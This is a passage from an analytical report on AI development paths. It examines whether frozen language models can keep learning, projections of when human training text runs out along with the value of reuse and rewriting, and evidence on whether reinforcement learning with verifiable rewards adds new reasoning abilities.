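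The paradigm-shift route exists because current models are still weak at continual learning, building models of the world, making decisions and forming new concepts. Researchers disagree about whether existing architectures can overcome these weaknesses. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* notes that the recursive route can stall when nobody can reliably evaluate the improvements.

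Genewein's list gives only limited support to any one path. He describes what might follow AGI, so he could think that language models will reach AGI and that a different paradigm will replace them later. He also treats AlphaZero's self-play as a form of recursive self-improvement, so learning from experience appears under more than one of his headings.

### Whether a frozen model can keep learning

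Herd, Hassabis and Genewein all say that current models lack continual learning. If a model with frozen weights could get the same benefit by reading and writing text, developers could stay on the language-model path. If getting that benefit requires changing the weights, they have to move at least as far as the mixed path.

Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a model's weights must change for it to keep learning. He imagines an RL agent learning the video game Breakout from scratch over a million steps, while a language-model-style network learns to imitate everything it does. The imitator then plays alone for another 10 million moves with its weights frozen. The original agent would keep discovering better strategies over that many moves. Byrnes thinks the imitator wouldn't, because with fixed weights it would have to reproduce in its temporary activations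 what millions of weight changes would have done to the agent's network. He says the only practical way to find out where a learning algorithm ends up after millions of steps is to run it.

Byrnes extends the point to models that have undergone RL with a second thought experiment. He imagines training a language model on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can read while answering. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and so on. A student would take weeks to work through these ideas, and her brain would change as she learned, whereas the model's weights would stay the same as it read.

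The cause is the model's limited depth. A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results from lower layers at earlier positions, but not from higher layers. If working out what a matrix is takes 60 layers, the result is available only from layer 61 upwards, which may leave too few layers to work out what an eigenvector is.

#### Learning from text the model writes

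A commenter named Alex replied that a model can get around the limit by writing. It works out part of an idea, writes it down, and reads the text back in through its first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens performs up to a million layers of computation in sequence. It could write an explanation of matrices that its early layers can absorb quickly, and RL could train it to write better explanations.

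Byrnes answers that the books in the context window already explain what a matrix is, so if they didn't help the model, another paragraph of explanation won't. Another commenter observed that the channel is also narrow, because information can pass from the model's top layers back to its bottom layers only through the tokens it chooses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most about 17 bits.

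Byrnes is probably right that a long context doesn't automatically substitute for learning. But a model doesn't need to understand a textbook in one pass if it can write intermediate explanations that are easier than any in the book. Whether it can depends on how far the new ideas are from what its weights already encode, which neither Byrnes nor Alex has measured. Alex accepts that today's models would fail the linear algebra test, but thinks later ones might pass.

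The published evidence is thin. One reader cited a paper in which a network imitated the recorded learning of an RL agent and then seemed to outperform it. Byrnes pointed out that the network had probably seen the agent's later, better games, so it could have copied the strategy without learning how to learn, and the reader conceded that he'd misread the graph. Another commenter built a tiny network that imitated a standard method for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The network was trained on runs of 50 steps and was still learning at step 100. However, that method only has to track counts and averages, which is much simpler than inventing a concept.

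ARC-AGI-3 is harder for Byrnes to dismiss, because its environments were new and the models' weights were frozen. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% in a set-up with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. Better handling of what the model had already seen therefore made a large difference without any change to the weights. However, these environments are small, and a player can master one without developing many new concepts that build on one another.

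#### How much new learning the work requires

Alex's other reply may matter more to a funder. He doubts that automating AI research requires anything as deep as inventing linear algebra. Statistics, deep learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts, which the models learned in pretraining, and applying those concepts can still yield many improvements. If so, language models could transform AI research while remaining poor continual learners.

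Byrnes uses much the same idea to explain why models succeed at long coding tasks. He argues that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which he reckons would take 100 years without sleep, could program for eight hours without learning anything new. That explanation is plausible, but it makes his view hard to test with ordinary benchmarks, since he can attribute almost any success to what the model already knew. He expects models to fail on unusual private codebases and in genuinely new fields.

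*What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies cumulative learning as the weakest part of current language models' continual learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts, for example, picks up the next one faster and may understand the old ones better afterwards. But the essay also cautions that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal, and that language models have recently appeared to produce new mathematical insights without it.

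#### Changing the weights during use

Byrnes's main argument doesn't apply to a language model whose weights continue to change. He counts a program that collects an agent's experiences and trains on them in a loop as a real continual-learning algorithm. He separately believes that a closed group of language models couldn't invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, but doesn't argue for this at length. When a reader cited a recent mathematical system as evidence against him, he replied only that it had used a proof checker to check what was true, which human mathematicians managed without.

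The usual technical objection to weight updates is catastrophic forgetting. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives reasons to think this is a smaller problem for large language models. Researchers studied forgetting mostly in small networks. Larger networks forget less, partly because the changes that different tasks require overlap less. Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch. Developers already train language models in several different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out what the model learned in the previous one. Standard techniques such as weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights, also help a network keep its ability to learn.

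Several methods in use or under development in 2026 move experience out of the context window:

| Method | What changes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Written notes and document retrieval | A store of text outside the model | The model can read only so much of it at once |
| Compressed caches | Stored activations that stand in for long documents | Space in the context is still limited |
| Distillation | The weights, trained to act as if certain text were still in view | Expensive to repeat for every user and every experience |
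| Doc-to-LoRA | A small set of added weights, generated almost instantly | The additions may be too small to hold a new field |
| RL on live use | The weights, from users' interactions | Needs a reliable reward, and may damage older skills |

Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in February 2026, builds on a common way of adjusting a model cheaply. In place of retraining a large grid of weights, W, a developer adds the product of two thin ones:

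new weights = W + BA

If a weight matrix W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An update made by multiplying two smaller matrices, B and A, each with eight numbers on its shorter side, takes only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Sakana trains a second network to read a document and produce B and A without the usual fine-tuning. Byrnes says this doesn't count as real continual learning, and one of his readers suggests that much larger updates might. Still, the method shows that moving information from text into weights needn't take a long training run.

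Cursor goes further by running RL on data from people's actual use of its Composer coding model and releasing updates to all users as often as every five hours. By the definitions used here, this is continual learning from experience in a commercial language model. Frontier developers haven't widely adopted anything similar, partly because a raw record of an agent's work seldom shows which of its actions were good.

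A slower kind of learning already happens between releases. Developers record one model's failures and use them to train the next, so a family of models learns from use even though no single version does. One of Byrnes's readers proposes combining this with very long contexts. An agent would spend a few months learning a job in its context, and developers would then include its successes in the next training run. That might be enough for most office work, where the facts change gradually, but it wouldn't be enough for an agent that had to build each week's research on concepts it had invented the week before.

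### What would change each side's mind

Byrnes has said that success in the linear algebra experiment would be the strongest evidence against his view. Nobody has run it, but a version is feasible because a language model called Talkie was trained without modern text. Researchers could give Talkie textbooks on a science that developed later and ask it to solve problems the books don't cover. If it solved them, that would undermine Byrnes's claim that understanding has to be in the weights. Defenders of language models would have less reason to change their minds if Talkie failed, because they could still say that commercially important work rarely requires so much new learning.

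He also proposes a less demanding test, in which researchers would train an imitator on the early part of an RL agent's learning history, stopping well before the agent reaches its best play, and check whether the imitator improves beyond anything it saw. If it did, a frozen network would have learned how to learn.

A comparison in a real job would be more informative for choosing between the language-model and mixed paths. A company could have two copies of the same model work in an unfamiliar codebase for six months. Both would have good notes, but only one would have its weights regularly updated. If the updated copy increasingly outperformed the frozen one on new problems, people who expect notes and long contexts to suffice should take the mixed path more seriously. If the frozen copy did as well at lower cost, Herd and Hassabis would have less reason to treat continual learning as a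 missing piece.

People who think RL needs a pretrained starting point would have to reconsider if an agent that began with random weights learned open-ended software work without human examples. Sutton and Silver, by contrast, expect reliance on human data to hold language models back. They would find it hard to explain another few years of gains on the Epoch index at the present rate without a large increase in the share of training that comes from experience.

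## Whether human data is running out

Silver and Sutton's forecast relies partly on developers running short of useful human text. Others have said this has already happened. Elon Musk claimed in a livestream that AI training had used up essentially all human knowledge the year before, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes his claim.

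People who say human data is running out often conflate two claims. The first is that human data is scarce, so developers will soon have little more to add. The second is that human data limits models to roughly human-level ability, however much of it there is. Either claim could be true without the other, and scarcity is easier to measure.

### How much text there is

The standard estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they later revised. They start with Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly

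250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

After allowing for the uncertainty in each input, the researchers estimate a median of 510 trillion tokens of web text, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judge that developers can use only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model noticeably worse. They count each usable text up to five times because models can learn from it more than once. The result is an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens.

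The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4 times a year. Villalobos and colleagues average this trend with a second projection, based on how much computing power developers will be able to afford. They conclude that a single training run will use the whole stock of human text in about 2028, with an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032. The date comes earlier if developers train small models on extra text, which many do because small models are cheaper to run.

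A simplified version shows what drives the date. Suppose the usable stock is 100 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the indexed web, and the largest training set was 10 trillion at the start of 2024. If training sets grow g times a year and reuse makes each text worth k fresh ones, they meet the stock after

t = ln(10k) / ln(g) years

The faster growth rate in this table, 3.7 times a year, is Epoch AI's own figure for language datasets.

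| Value of each text with reuse | Training sets grow 2.4 times a year | Training sets grow 3.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reuse) | 2.6 years, mid-2026 | 1.8 years, late 2025 |
| 3 | 3.9 years, late 2027 | 2.6 years, mid-2026 |
| 5 | 4.5 years, mid-2028 | 3.0 years, end of 2026 |

Because developers' use of text grows exponentially, getting five times as much out of every text delays the date when text runs out by only 22 months at the slower growth rate and 15 months at the faster one. For the same reason, if the web held ten times as much usable text as Villalobos and colleagues estimate, developers would gain less than three years.

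Recent training runs are roughly in line with the forecast. Companies often keep their dataset sizes secret, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so total computation is easier to check. Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock of text to run out when training runs reach about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training). Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ and that training computation grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold increase would take 2.9 years from Grok 4's release in July 2025, which again gives 2028. Text use may grow more slowly than computation, though, because developers now use part of their computing power for RL, which needs hardly any new text.

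Musk was therefore probably wrong about the quantity of text, though developers may well have used most of the best text. Text is also scarcer in some languages than in others. Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, which would be 1.3 trillion of the 100 trillion tokens in the example. Developers are also losing access to text, since about 79% of large news sites now block AI companies' crawlers, according to Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026).

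The same team has already been wrong once, when it forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in a summary also called *Will we run out of data?*, attribute the later date to two discoveries. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models at least as well as books and scientific papers, which made the stock about five times larger, and reusing text expanded it by another two to five times. The date therefore depends heavily on what developers know how to do with the text they have.

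### Reading the same text more than once

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of reuse directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million weights on the same text up to 16 times, and compared them with models of the same size that read only fresh text. Their measure is

η = (fresh tokens that would give the same loss − unique tokens) / repeated tokens

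Suppose a model reads 1 billion tokens four times and performs as well as one that read 2.8 billion fresh tokens once. The 3 billion repeated tokens helped as much as 1.8 billion fresh ones would have, so η is 1.8/3, or 0.6.

A second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per weight. Chai and Xiong's fitted model predicts that, with a fixed amount of text, extra computation stops helping near that point. At 20 tokens per weight, five passes over a text would then be worth about 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as much as one pass, and at 300, ten passes would be worth about 5.5 times as much. Villalobos and colleagues assume 20 tokens per weight in their main projection, so their fivefold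 allowance for repetition looks a little generous. A threefold allowance moves the example's date from mid-2028 to late 2027.

After too many passes over the same text, a model starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text. This happens after fewer passes in larger models. When Chai and Xiong held the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to four for one with 2 billion.

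Better training methods can delay the damage. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), strong weight decay reduced overfitting by about 70%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) asked how good a model could get from just 200 million tokens if computation were unlimited. The best weight decay for the largest models was over 30 times the usual setting. The researchers also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one bigger model. They estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match these methods combined. In a more practical test on mathematics, a group of models that reread 4 billion tokens beat one trained in the usual way on 73 billion.

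Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found much the same with 100 million tokens. An earlier recipe reached its best loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP and then got worse with more computation. When they tuned the settings to each model's size and averaged several models together, the loss was below 3.20 at 10²⁰ FLOP and still falling.

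The fivefold saving is in addition to any saving from ordinary reuse, since the recipe that Kim and colleagues compared against already repeated its text. At frontier scale, the fivefold saving would delay the date by almost another two years. But their main experiments used about two millionths of the text in the 100-trillion-token example, and only their fitted curves suggest that the saving would hold at larger scales. The methods also use a lot of computation, which is reasonable if, by the figures they cite, spending on computation grows fourfold a year and web text grows by 3%.

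### Text that models write

Language models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Most of the evidence that such text helps in pretraining comes from rewriting, where a model turns a web page into another format, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested this in two settings. In one, human text was plentiful and an existing model did the rewriting. The best share of rewritten text in the training data rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% at 10²² FLOP, even after counting the compute used for rewriting. At that scale, a model with 22 billion weights trained partly on rewritten text needed 0.983 bits to predict each byte of unseen text, compared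 with 1.061 for a model trained only on human text. Some of that gain probably came from the rewriter, which had been trained on better collections of code and mathematics.

The other setting mostly removed that advantage. Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of human text. Their rewriter was the same size as the final model and had learned from the same text, plus 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten as examples. When they trained on the human text alone, results got worse after three passes. Adding rewrites beat the best human-only run at every model size they tried, up to 3 billion weights, so most of the improvement must have come from learning more from the same text. The benefit was smaller with a different collection of web text.

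Javed's objection to synthetic data was that somebody has to decide which data is good. Here, that took little more than four instructions to the rewriter and an automatic check of its work. But other experiments suggest that rewriting only works when plenty of human text remains in the mix:

- *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) covers more than 1,000 models. The best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text, and rephrased text alone did worse than ordinary web pages.
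- In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), text that a model wrote from scratch did worse than every kind of rephrasing.
- The rewriting method in *BeyondWeb* (2025) improved scores by 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points over an earlier synthetic dataset, but rewriters with more than 3 billion weights added little.

A model that repeatedly trains on its own output can also lose the variety of human writing, a problem called model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. A newer approach, described in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), trains the rewriter to produce the text that the final model learns most from, while staying faithful to the source page.

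### Images, private messages and paid writers

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much other kinds of human data could add. They count an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens, so the world's online images come to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. If all of that were as useful as text, adding it to the 500 trillion in the example with fivefold reuse would delay the date by about 20 months. Nobody has shown that it is that useful, although models learn something from combining images and text. Private messages and closed social networks would delay the date by about a year and a half, but using them would badly violate people's privacy.

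Paying people to write is an impractical way to get bulk text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is about 88 trillion tokens, which would nearly double the example's usable stock but delay its exhaustion by less than nine months.

Companies pay for human writing anyway, presumably because they want particular kinds of it. Exame reports that Reddit's licences bring in about $60 million a year. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 report on AI companies buying used books, describes orders of between 1,000 and 1 million copies. A million different books of 100,000 words each would contain 0.1 trillion words, or about 0.1% of the usable web. Buying them makes sense only if a model learns something from a page of a book that it doesn't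 learn from the average web page. The same reasoning applies to work that companies commission from experts, such as worked solutions in medicine or law. Buyers seldom publish how much this work improves their models, so its return is hard to compare with that of reusing or rewriting existing text.

### Why scarcity doesn't settle which path wins

Estimates of how much human data is left can't test the claim that human data caps a model's ability, because the claim doesn't depend on the supply running out. Even if the web were endless, a model could read everything people had written about a disease and still not know the result of a drug trial that nobody had run.

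The rewriting experiments offer a little evidence on this. Roberts and colleagues' model predicted text better than its own rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, even though it was trained with 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of the rewriter's training computation. So a model isn't strictly limited to the ability of whoever produces its training text. However, the model had also read a great deal of human text, and predicting web pages better than a small language model is far from outperforming human experts.

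AlphaGo Master is better evidence, because it started from human games and still surpassed human players through RL. Imitation alone probably does have a ceiling for knowledge of the physical world. Villalobos and colleagues think that models will eventually need to learn from interactions or experiments to surpass what people know about the real world. This supports learning from experience at some stage, which both the mixed and experience-first paths include.

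Scarcity gives even less support to the experience-first path, because developers can keep using the same text to pretrain new models after they run out of new text. They can use extra computing power to train models with more weights, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate could help as much as scaling up ordinary training by up to a hundredfold before the gains level off. They can also use it for reusing or rewriting text, or for RL, where the model's own attempts supply new training data. To argue from scarcity to the experience-first path, someone would have to show that starting from human text makes the final system worse. The prices that companies now pay for human text suggest they value it more as it gets harder to obtain.

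If fresh text runs short around 2028, the most likely effect is that developers shift more of their spending towards RL on top of pretrained models. That would make the mixed path more likely, provided RL can teach those models things they don't already know.

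## What the gains from verifiable rewards show

Mathematics and programming are the easiest fields in which to study whether RL can teach a pretrained model anything new, because a program can check millions of attempts. Models trained on these checks, a method called RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), score far higher, but researchers disagree about whether they gain new abilities or use old ones more reliably. The answer affects how far developers can get by adding more RL.

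### One training step by hand

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a good example because it went straight from pretraining to RL and the company published its method. DeepSeek used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, like the algorithm that trained LinkedIn's bug-fixing agent, compares each attempt with the average of its group (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

Suppose the question is the sum of the primes below 20, and the model gives five answers: 77, 77, 78, 75 and 58. The last three are wrong, because the model counted 1 as a prime, left out 2 and left out 19. The program gives the two correct answers a reward of 1 and the others 0. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

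advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.6/0.49, or about +1.22, and each wrong one has −0.4/0.49, or about −0.82. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer's tokens in proportion to these numbers.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question. If eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1, but if only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87. The algorithm also limits how much one update can change a token's probability and applies a small penalty when the model drifts from a recent copy of itself.

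DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the model's most common answer from 16 attempts at each question.

R1-Zero's training did not grade the individual steps of a solution. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution includes a pointless detour, the detour is reinforced too. Even so, R1-Zero learned to write much longer solutions, in which it often wrote "wait" and rechecked a step. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that RL can produce advanced reasoning without anyone demonstrating it. But they also report that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.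 R1-Zero was probably trained on many examples of people and machines correcting their own mistakes, so RL may only have taught it to do this more often.

### Giving the untrained model more attempts

If a model already has an ability but seldom uses it, the ability should show up when the model gets many attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

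pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% success rate looks nearly useless on a single attempt, but the probability that it succeeds at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

RL can raise a model's average score on one attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. For example, a model might initially solve each of two problems 2% of the time, then after RL solve one 95% of the time and never solve the other. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt would rise from 2% to 47.5%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts would fall from 87% to 50%.

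Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had between 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the largest starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

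A model can guess the answer to a mathematics problem, so some of the starting models' late successes might have been luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems the models had solved. Of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics questions, the starting model gave at least one sound solution to 24, and the trained model to 23. The pattern was much the same in programming, where it is almost impossible to guess code that passes every test.

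They also followed one model through training. Its success rate on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 kept falling. Making the trained model's output more random didn't restore its pass@256. With each of six RL algorithms, the trained model's single-attempt score remained more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. A developer could therefore gain a lot from better RL even if a model never learned to solve problems it couldn't already solve.

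Yue and colleagues tested a small model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation, and it beat its own starting model however many attempts both had. They conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning and that current RLVR can't. But R1 had itself learned partly through RL, so the contrast between distillation and RL isn't clean. R1 was also far larger and had far more pretraining, so this comparison can't show how much of what the small model learned came from R1's RL. Distillation also requires a better model to copy, so it can't explain how the best model got ahead.

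### ProRL and the later tests

The best-known evidence on the other side is ProRL, an Nvidia project from 2025 that ran RL for much longer than most academic work. It trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using about 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). The developers reported that on some tasks the starting model always failed, however many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded every time. If longer training was the reason, the models Yue's team tested hadn't had enough RL.

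Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on ProRL, later tested the released ProRL models more extensively in *The Invisible Leash*. They gave the models from before and after RL the same number of attempts at each problem, usually thousands, and recorded which problems each model solved at least once.

| Model after RL | Only the trained model solved it | Only the starting model solved it | Both solved it |
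|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL version 2, 1.5 billion weights | 48 | 175 | 2,388 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 26 | 86 | 2,685 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 28 | 56 | 2,715 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 8 | 23 | 2,418 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 16 | 23 | 2,474 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes are bound to be chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts will sometimes miss it altogether. But if RL had made no difference, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses, and 48 gains against 175 losses is far too lopsided for that. The Phi-4 model's 16 gains and 23 losses, though, could easily be chance.

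ProRL's gains were still real on some tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, including one version of graph colouring, the trained model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. Of the 48 problems it gained, 39 were outside mathematics. This suggests that RL adds most where the starting model has had less practice, and that results from mathematics may understate what it can do elsewhere. (The starting model was itself a distilled copy of R1, so it had already had a lot of practice at mathematics.)

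More often, RL made the model far more reliable at something it could already do. On a harder version of graph colouring, ProRL solved 96% of problems in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt and the starting model solved 4%, but within 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

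Wu and colleagues also compared imitation and RL more fairly than Yue's team did, by training the same starting model on the same problems with each method. On all six tests, the model solved at least as many problems within 256 attempts after imitation as it had before. After RL, it solved fewer on four of them. On Minerva, RL led 41% to 36% with one attempt, but imitation led 67% to 55% with 256. Imitation had an advantage in this comparison because it used complete worked solutions, while RL used only whether the model's answers were right.

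Other researchers have had more success using RL to take a model beyond its starting abilities. In one experiment, they updated the model only on problems it had not yet solved, which raised pass@256 above the starting model's level on hard tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the same for a curriculum, which orders the training problems so that each prepares the model for later ones. Both results would make sense if ordinary RLVR trains mostly on problems the model can already solve. The narrowing that Yue and Wu found would then be a fault of the usual training recipe, which developers could fix.

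### When reliability amounts to ability

Pass@k works well for short problems but becomes misleading for long ones. In an example from Byrnes, a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, and the starting model gets each step right 10% of the time. It completes the task once in 10²⁰ attempts (0.1²⁰), so no practical test would observe a success. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

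Even though the starting model could already take every step, the results would look like ProRL's strongest ones, in which the starting model always fails and the trained model often succeeds. Byrnes therefore doubts that ProRL produced new kinds of solution, and he points out that its published curves stop at 256 attempts. But he isn't confident that it didn't.

The distinction matters much less to someone judging what the system can do. A model that completes a task a third of the time is useful, or dangerous, in ways that a model that never completes it isn't. Small improvements in reliability per step also make a large difference on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish a 100-step task 0.6% of the time, and at 99% it would finish 37% of the time. So for years, developers could keep increasing the length of the tasks their models complete, using only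 steps that the models learned from human text.

The distinction matters more for forecasting. If RL only makes known steps reliable, models will remain weak wherever people haven't written down the right steps. If it also finds new steps, it can improve models in fields where people have written little. The published tests suggest that, at the scale of academic experiments, RL mostly makes known steps reliable and occasionally finds new ones. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for a 2026 frontier model, which would have had far more RL. A developer that has such a model from both before and after RL could settle much of the argument with a few thousand attempts per problem.

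### How much a pass or a fail can teach

A separate argument for the importance of imitation comes from information theory. Information theorists measure what a result tells you in bits, and the answer depends on how predictable the result was. For an attempt that passes with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The average information from a pass-or-fail result is largest at a pass rate of 50%, where it equals one bit. At 10% it is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is only 0.08, because the attempt will almost certainly fail and seeing it fail tells you very little. The model learns no more than this from the result, even if the attempt is tens of thousands of tokens long.

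Pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token. In one experiment on rewritten web text, a good model needed about 0.98 bits to predict each byte, or roughly four bits per token. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of web text contain about 40,000 bits, whereas a pass-or-fail reward for a 10,000-token attempt yields one bit if the model passes half the time.

DeepSeek published enough detail to estimate the totals for R1-Zero. Its RL ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, which makes about 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, the checker supplied at most 0.67 megabytes of information, about as much data as the text of a novel. (This ignores a separate reward for formatting the answer correctly.) Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 59 trillion bits at four bits per token, which is 11 million times as much. *The Art of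 Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. Pretraining therefore supplied about 400,000 times as much information per GPU-hour.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses this kind of comparison to argue that scaling up RL is a very inefficient way to improve models. In July 2026 Byrnes used it to argue that language models still owe most of their ability to imitation. He estimates that even if RLVR took half of all training computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He also gives the example of an imaginary task that a random model would complete once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Raising the success rate to 0.1% through pretraining multiplies it by 10⁹⁷, which is 322 doublings. Raising it from there to 90% through RL takes only about ten more.

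He still considers RL important, because a model that works 90% of the time is far more useful than one that works 0.1% of the time. He thinks a model learns from text how to backtrack, question an assumption or switch strategy, and RL teaches it when to do each. He also points out that companies still buy a lot of human-made training data, and that the reasoning models write before they answer is still mostly readable. He would expect heavy RL to make this reasoning unreadable, because RLVR rewards only the answer.

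Readable reasoning is weaker evidence than it seems that reinforcement learning leaves a model's reasoning readable, because developers take steps to keep it that way. R1-Zero, which was trained without such steps, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for using one language, even though this made the model slightly less accurate.

#### Why bits can mislead

Bits measure how surprising data is, which has little to do with how useful it is. Most of what a model takes in from the web is facts such as which pastry a particular bakery sells, as one of Byrnes's readers put it, while a good general method for solving problems might take up very little space. The whole GRPO procedure fits in a short program. Much of the surprise in web text also comes from noise, such as phone numbers, that no model could learn to predict.

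RL can also supply information that no text contains. Human writing may show how people solve a type of problem, but not which mistakes this model tends to make on it. A few thousand bits about those mistakes could improve the model more than another billion bits of web pages, especially after it has been trained on most of the good ones.

The limit also applies only to information from the checker, not to what the model can work out for itself. The only feedback AlphaZero got from each game was whether it had won, lost or drawn. It still surpassed the play humans had developed over centuries, because it could search through the consequences of its moves and learn from what it found. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, so strictly speaking AlphaZero needed no information beyond those rules, only computation. The same is true of much of mathematics, but not of laboratory science.

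How companies divide their training budgets is some evidence that the bits from RL are unusually valuable. A company that understood its own training would divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on RL did as much good as the last dollar spent on pretraining. If leading developers spend a fifth or more of their training computation on RL, they presumably think the few bits it provides are worth that much computation. But this is evidence about the value of the next dollar spent on RL, so it is consistent with Byrnes's claim that pretraining has supplied most of the ability so far.

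The argument from information therefore supports Byrnes's view of where today's abilities came from, but it is a poor way to predict how much RL will add next, which researchers can measure more directly.

### What more computing power buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring how RLVR improves with computation. They trained models on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tracked the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems they had held back. They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as the amount of computation C grows:

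R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the model approaches. M is the amount of computation that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

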